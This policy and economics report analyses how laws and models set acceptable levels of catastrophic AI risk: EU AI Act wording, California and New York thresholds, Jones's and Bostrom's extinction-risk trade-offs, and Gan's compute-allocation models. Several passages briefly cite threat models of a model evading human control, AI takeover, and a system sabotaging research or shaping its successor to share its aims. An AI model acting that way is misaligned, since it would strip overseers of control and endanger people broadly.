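A provider doesn't have to follow the chapter's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. Stealing the weaker model would add little danger, so the exemption makes sense for each model on its own. But as downloadable models improve, more powerful models qualify for it. Limits on marginal risk are hard to apply for the same reason, because the baseline keeps moving.

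Small and medium-sized companies can comply in simpler ways, such as by reporting in less detail. The AI Office may also exempt them from some reporting or help them work with outside evaluators. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the new text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also focuses support for innovation on small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies.

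A dangerous model can kill as many people whether a small company or a large one built it, so expected loss is no reason to ask less of small companies. The EU proportionality test does give a reason, because the same paperwork is a heavier burden on a company with 40 employees than on Google. The chapter handles this conflict sensibly by reducing reporting for small providers while still requiring them to keep risks acceptable.

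### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include software that sorts job applications and AI that helps to run power grids. EU institutions disagreed about how far providers of these systems should have to reduce risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required them to reduce it "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable because it did not let providers take cost into account, and a provider can always add one more safeguard.

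Suppose a system has an expected loss of €1 million, and each extra safeguard costs €100,000 and halves the loss that remains:

| Safeguard | Expected loss averted | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| First | €500,000 | 0.2 |
| Second | €250,000 | 0.4 |
| Third | €125,000 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | €62,500 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | €31,250 | 3.2 |

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the provider stops after three safeguards. Under ALARP, if costs can be up to three times the benefits, it stops after four. If it has to reduce risk as far as possible, it must add every available safeguard.

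The Commission's AI proposal borrowed the phrase "as far as possible" from EU rules on medical devices but left out their definition, which excludes safeguards that would worsen the balance between a device's benefits and risks. In 2010, the Commission had objected to a medical-device standard that let manufacturers consider cost. After the standard changed, the organisations that certify devices reported that they were unsure where risk reduction should stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document.

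Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule this strict encourages companies to hide their trade-offs. Their evidence is a few reactions from an industry that had good reason to want a looser rule, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed limiting the duty to the risks "most likely to occur". That would have been a poor rule for catastrophes, because it could exclude a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths while covering frequent minor errors. The European Parliament preferred to cover "reasonably foreseeable" risks. It wanted providers to reduce them "as far as technically feasible", until the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

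The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". It keeps Parliament's phrase about feasibility but drops the word "reasonably".

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads this as a version of ALARP. The Act's wording only partly supports that reading. The fifth safeguard in the example is technically feasible, however little it achieves, because engineers could build it. But a court could still rely on the word "adequate" and the general principle of proportionality to let the provider leave it out.

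The July amendments postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Catastrophe by numbers in California and New York

California and New York use numerical thresholds to define a catastrophe. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

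TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that New York's bill originally addressed "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state later adopted California's definition. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier version of SB 53 had also used a threshold of 100 people.

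| | California and New York |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Causes that count | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading human control |

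A risk counts as catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material", but neither law gives a minimum probability. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and decide whether to release a model. In California, they must also follow that framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law sets no maximum risk, so a developer that follows a weak framework can still comply.

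SB 53 includes something close to the Asilomar principle. In the law's opening findings, California's legislature stated that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But the legislature was expressing a hope, and the duties in the law are mainly about disclosure.

### What a fixed threshold leaves out

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing one incident of a kind that the laws cover, and that 1% is high enough to be material. The table ignores injuries and property damage:

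| Deaths in the incident | Expected deaths | Catastrophic under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | No |
| 60 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 1 million | 10,000 | Yes |
| 8 billion | 80 million | Yes |

The law covers a risk that could kill 60 people but not one that could kill 40. It adds no further duties if the risk is human extinction, even though the expected loss, at the same probability, is more than 130 million times that of 60 deaths. A developer can set stricter tiers for worse outcomes in its own framework, but the law doesn't require it to.

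The definition also excludes some large losses. A thousand separate incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 40,000 deaths, but none would reach the threshold. If a model directing air traffic made a mistake that killed 300 people, the accident would probably fall outside the definition too, because it involved no weapon, crime or escape from control.

The two halves of the threshold are roughly consistent for deaths, because $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life. Both figures are far lower than the Delphi study's thresholds for a catastrophe.

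A low, fixed threshold is reasonable for deciding who has to write and publish a safety plan. Companies can check in advance whether the law covers them, and the cost is small for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only five to eight companies are covered. The same threshold would be a poor basis for requiring more burdensome precautions. A six-month delay might be excessive for avoiding a 1% chance of 60 deaths but far too short for avoiding a 1% chance of extinction.

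The revenue threshold reflects a company's ability to pay more closely than the danger of its models. A developer with $400 million in revenue has fewer duties than a larger competitor with an equally dangerous model. The EU's computing threshold, by contrast, could cover too many companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5–15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

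California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department doesn't have to review the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

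## Paying for safety in computing power and delay

If a law requires a developer to test a model for another six months, customers wait longer for a better one. Chips used for safety experiments are also unavailable for training the next system or serving customers. Whether these sacrifices are worthwhile depends on how valuable AI's benefits are and how much danger the delay removes.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

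Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked when people should keep using a technology that makes them much richer but might kill everyone. A 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's annual consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore brings 10% growth and an expected loss of life worth 6% of consumption (1% × 6), so people should do it. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% and they should never turn it on.

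As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, until further growth no longer justifies the risk of extinction. If that risk is 1% a year, they should stop taking it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich (log utility), consumption has to rise 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

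Jones also modelled a one-time choice between adopting AI permanently and never using it, with all the extinction risk arriving at once. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. "Longer lives" means AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
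|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the bottom two rows, a person's satisfaction has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth adds little. That limit doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones says they are in the same units as extinction risk, because both change life expectancy. With his discount rate of 1% a year, halving the death rate makes a life worth a third more. That alone justifies a risk of up to 25%, since a 75% chance of a life worth a third more has the same expected value as keeping the current one.

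The sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is below every cut-off in the table. The concerned group's 20% is above the cut-offs for wealth alone in the bottom two rows, but below all the cut-offs that also count longer lives. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to build the technology, depending on how much they expect it to lengthen lives.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the 7.1% cut-off fell to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that people value. But the 30% cut-off rose to 91%, because future generations would also live longer. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, but notes that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

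### Waiting until AI is safer

Jones leaves out the possibility of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding a six-month pause that lowers the annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With AI bringing 30% growth a year, the gain in safety outweighed the delay in growth only if extra consumption lost its value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. Houlden later corrected an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases.

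Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and asks when they should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares their position to that of a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. If it kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, compared with the 40 years that people now have left on average. If the only choice were between launching it immediately and never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%:

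(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

But 97% is only the point at which the average number of years is equal. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the average stays the same. He therefore adds risk aversion, discounting and the option to wait.

Suppose the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research halves that risk every year. If life expectancy is 40 years, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting.

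| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 5% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

A person alive today should want to wait between two and three years. If safety research removed only a tenth of the risk each year, waiting one year would barely change their chance of survival, and waiting longer would lower it. Very fast safety progress also shortens the best delay, because the risk soon becomes small.

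Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study that system instead of weaker predecessors. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then hold back full deployment for months or a few years, depending on test results. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes.

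The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations, which he set aside for later work. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, a one-year delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by just 1 in 1.6 million. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself showed that counting future generations could justify very long delays.

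### Danger per month and danger per step

Delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows Bostrom's earlier work in separating two sources of danger. State hazard accumulates each month that a system of a given ability exists, because the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far developers advance, regardless of their speed.

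Suppose development takes 12 months and 12 steps, and that each month and each step adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ:

12 months: H = 12 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.01 = 0.24, or a 21% chance

24 months: H = 24 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.01 = 0.36, or a 30% chance

Taking twice as long over the same steps makes a catastrophe more likely unless safety research cuts both hazards by more than a third. If it halved them, the 24-month path would have a 16% chance of catastrophe, which is lower than the chance on the faster path.

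A complete pause stops the steps, but the systems already in use remain dangerous. Developers may also keep buying chips during a pause, so they advance faster when it ends. In Gan's model, this faster advance can reduce the total danger because developers spend less time at the most dangerous levels. Bostrom considers it a risk because society would have less time to adapt to each new system. Gan's result depends on a step being equally dangerous at any speed, which seems doubtful if hurried developers make more mistakes.

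### Taking computing power from customers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used these two hazards to study where extra computing power for safety should come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, one developer initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research (making models more capable), 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

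The 18-month development period and the risk figures come from the example behind the AI Futures Project's 1% monthly cap. Gan inferred how productive safety research would have to be by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start caused that example's fall in takeover risk from 75% to 40%. On that assumption, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this rate, so every result in the two papers depends on a judgement about takeover risk and on Gan's interpretation of it.

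More computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers also learn from systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore makes learning only about a fifth faster.

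A regulator can make customers give up 11.5% of the value of the service they would otherwise receive over the 18 months. If the developer spreads this loss evenly, safety gets about 15% of its computing power throughout, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer concentrates it at the start, safety's share begins at more than a third and drops back to 5% by about month 15, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%.

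Extra safety work is more effective when done early because the knowledge gained protects every later system. Customers also lose less, since the developer has fewer chips at the start and its models are less useful. When development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, after most of the extra safety work is finished.

When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the same approach lowered it to 14%. That is a smaller drop in percentage points than the one from 75% to 51%, but the cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases. The 25% starting figure is still a judgement, so the second result doesn't confirm the first.

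Others expect safety work to become more productive, which would favour saving some of the effort for later. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most from the finished system, and the AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time near the end, when more capable AI could help with the research. Gan calculates that raising the safety share relative to the customers' share could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months.

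Taking computing power from capability research instead of from customers would give safety researchers more time, but it would also delay the finished system. Customers lose a lot from that delay if they can use the chips that become free once development ends. In Gan's main case, the extra computing power for safety should come from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5% of the total after development. If they could use less, capability research should contribute too.

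Research should also contribute if customers have already given up a lot. The table assumes that they can use all the freed chips:

| Service customers give up | Chance of catastrophe if only customers contribute | If research can contribute too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

The advantage of slowing research also depends on how productive safety work is. At Gan's assumed productivity, an extra unit of safety work removes 25% more hazard if its computing power comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. At less than about a sixth of that productivity, taking the computing power from research removes less hazard than taking it from customers, because the extra months of danger outweigh what researchers learn.

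### A risk cap with a deadline

A cap like the AI Futures Project's could slow a country's developers so much that a rival overtakes them. The group estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped. Gan asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a regulator can promise both to keep the hazard below a cap and to delay development by at most 12 months.

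Gan sets the cap at about 0.049 a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, giving a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The hazard would have to be halved 5.8 times to reach the cap. Even if the developer devotes all of its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the cap takes 17.2 months (using unrounded figures).

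The developer has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for the permitted delay. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, 5.8 halvings would take more than 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. The lowest productivity that could possibly work is:

17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57 times the assumed level

Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee success, because a developer that puts everything into safety for 30 months never builds the final system. Gan found a plan that works at 0.69. For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can run the original 18-month research programme with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and keep using the rest for safety.

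At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years' service. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, they lose 4.1% under a less demanding version with 7.5 months of preparation. Better evidence about productivity would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make any system safer, because regulators could avoid unnecessary delay.

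Gan says the figures "are not estimates". The minimum of 0.57 depends on the starting risk as well as on productivity. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the hazard would be about a fifth of the assumed hazard. If the regulator kept the same cap, 3.6 halvings would then be enough, and safety research would need to be only about 0.35 times as productive as assumed. Gan's own minimum stays at 0.57 when the risk is lower because the cap becomes stricter in the same proportion.

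### Proposed and actual shares

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In May 2024, it disbanded the team responsible for this research. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

Even a developer that kept such a promise might soon devote only a small share of its computing power to safety. If its computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20% of the original amount would be only 1.25% of the total after two years. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by calling for at least a third of AI research and development spending to go to safety and ethical use, so that the amount grows with the budget. For the developer in Gan's scenario, which uses 55% of its computing power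 for research of both kinds, a third would be about 18% of the total.

The AI Futures Project's example is much stricter. At least 70% of a company's computing power would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, which leaves no more than 5% for improving models. Auditors can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so the group would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then be helping its competitors. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once publication seemed to be working.

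Another of its proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The rule would slow development most if AI were improving fast, so people who expect slow progress would have less reason to object. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

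Fixed-share rules limit how fast developers can move, but the remaining risk depends on how well safety research works. A risk cap limits the risk instead, so the delay grows if safety research goes badly. Fixed shares need less information to enforce. In Gan's tests, they performed only slightly worse when the regulator didn't know how productive safety research would be, as long as safety work didn't also make models more capable. When it did, a regulator who had known this in advance could have chosen shares that lowered the chance of catastrophe by up to about 6 more percentage points, at the smallest of the three costs to customers.

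Developers publish little about how much computing power they use for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites an Anthropic estimate that safety received about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026, based on staff's best efforts to label the work. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of that year. If that week was typical, safety received about 4% of the total, even if all the rest went to research. Research and development took roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and half in 2025, but those figures don't separate safety from other research.

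In Gan's model, the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research if that research uses more than 64% of the total. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending went on something other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so research's share could be below 64%.

### Why competing developers spend too little

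Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) study the race between developers in a model where competing firms, or a single planner, decide once how to divide resources between speed and safety.

A hypothetical example shows why the firms and the planner might choose differently. Two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each chooses either a large safety programme or a small one. If both choose the same size, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one chooses a small programme, that firm moves faster and its chance rises to 70%. A firm with a large programme adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a firm with a small one adds 6 points. A catastrophe would cost each firm $200 billion and society as a whole $10 trillion.

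| Firm A's programme | Firm B's programme | Chance of catastrophe | A's expected winnings | A's expected loss | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4% | $50 billion | $8 billion | $42 billion |
| Small | Large | 8% | $70 billion | $16 billion | $54 billion |
| Large | Small | 8% | $30 billion | $16 billion | $14 billion |
| Small | Small | 12% | $50 billion | $24 billion | $26 billion |

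A gains $12 billion by choosing the small programme whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose it, although each would be $16 billion better off if both chose the large one. Each firm's choice raises society's expected loss by $400 billion (4% of $10 trillion), but the firm itself bears only $8 billion of that.

The result depends on how much cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning. If it raised that chance by only 5 percentage points, the firm would gain $5 billion and lose $8 billion, so both firms would keep their large programmes. Investors who expect one company to take most of the market make the problem worse, because they increase the reward for being first.

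Ending the race wouldn't by itself produce the right amount of safety. A firm with no competitors would still pay at most $8 billion for a programme worth $400 billion to society, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Minimum safety shares that apply to every competitor deal with both problems. Each firm in the example would then be better off than in an unregulated race, so it would have a commercial reason to support the rule.

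One country's regulator can't impose those shares on developers abroad. Axios' *First look* describes a July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project for the United States, China and other major powers to delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would share everything except their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that outsiders could check their work. In the example, a firm that secretly cut its safety programme while its rival kept to the agreement would gain $12 billion, so each side would need a way to check what the other was doing.
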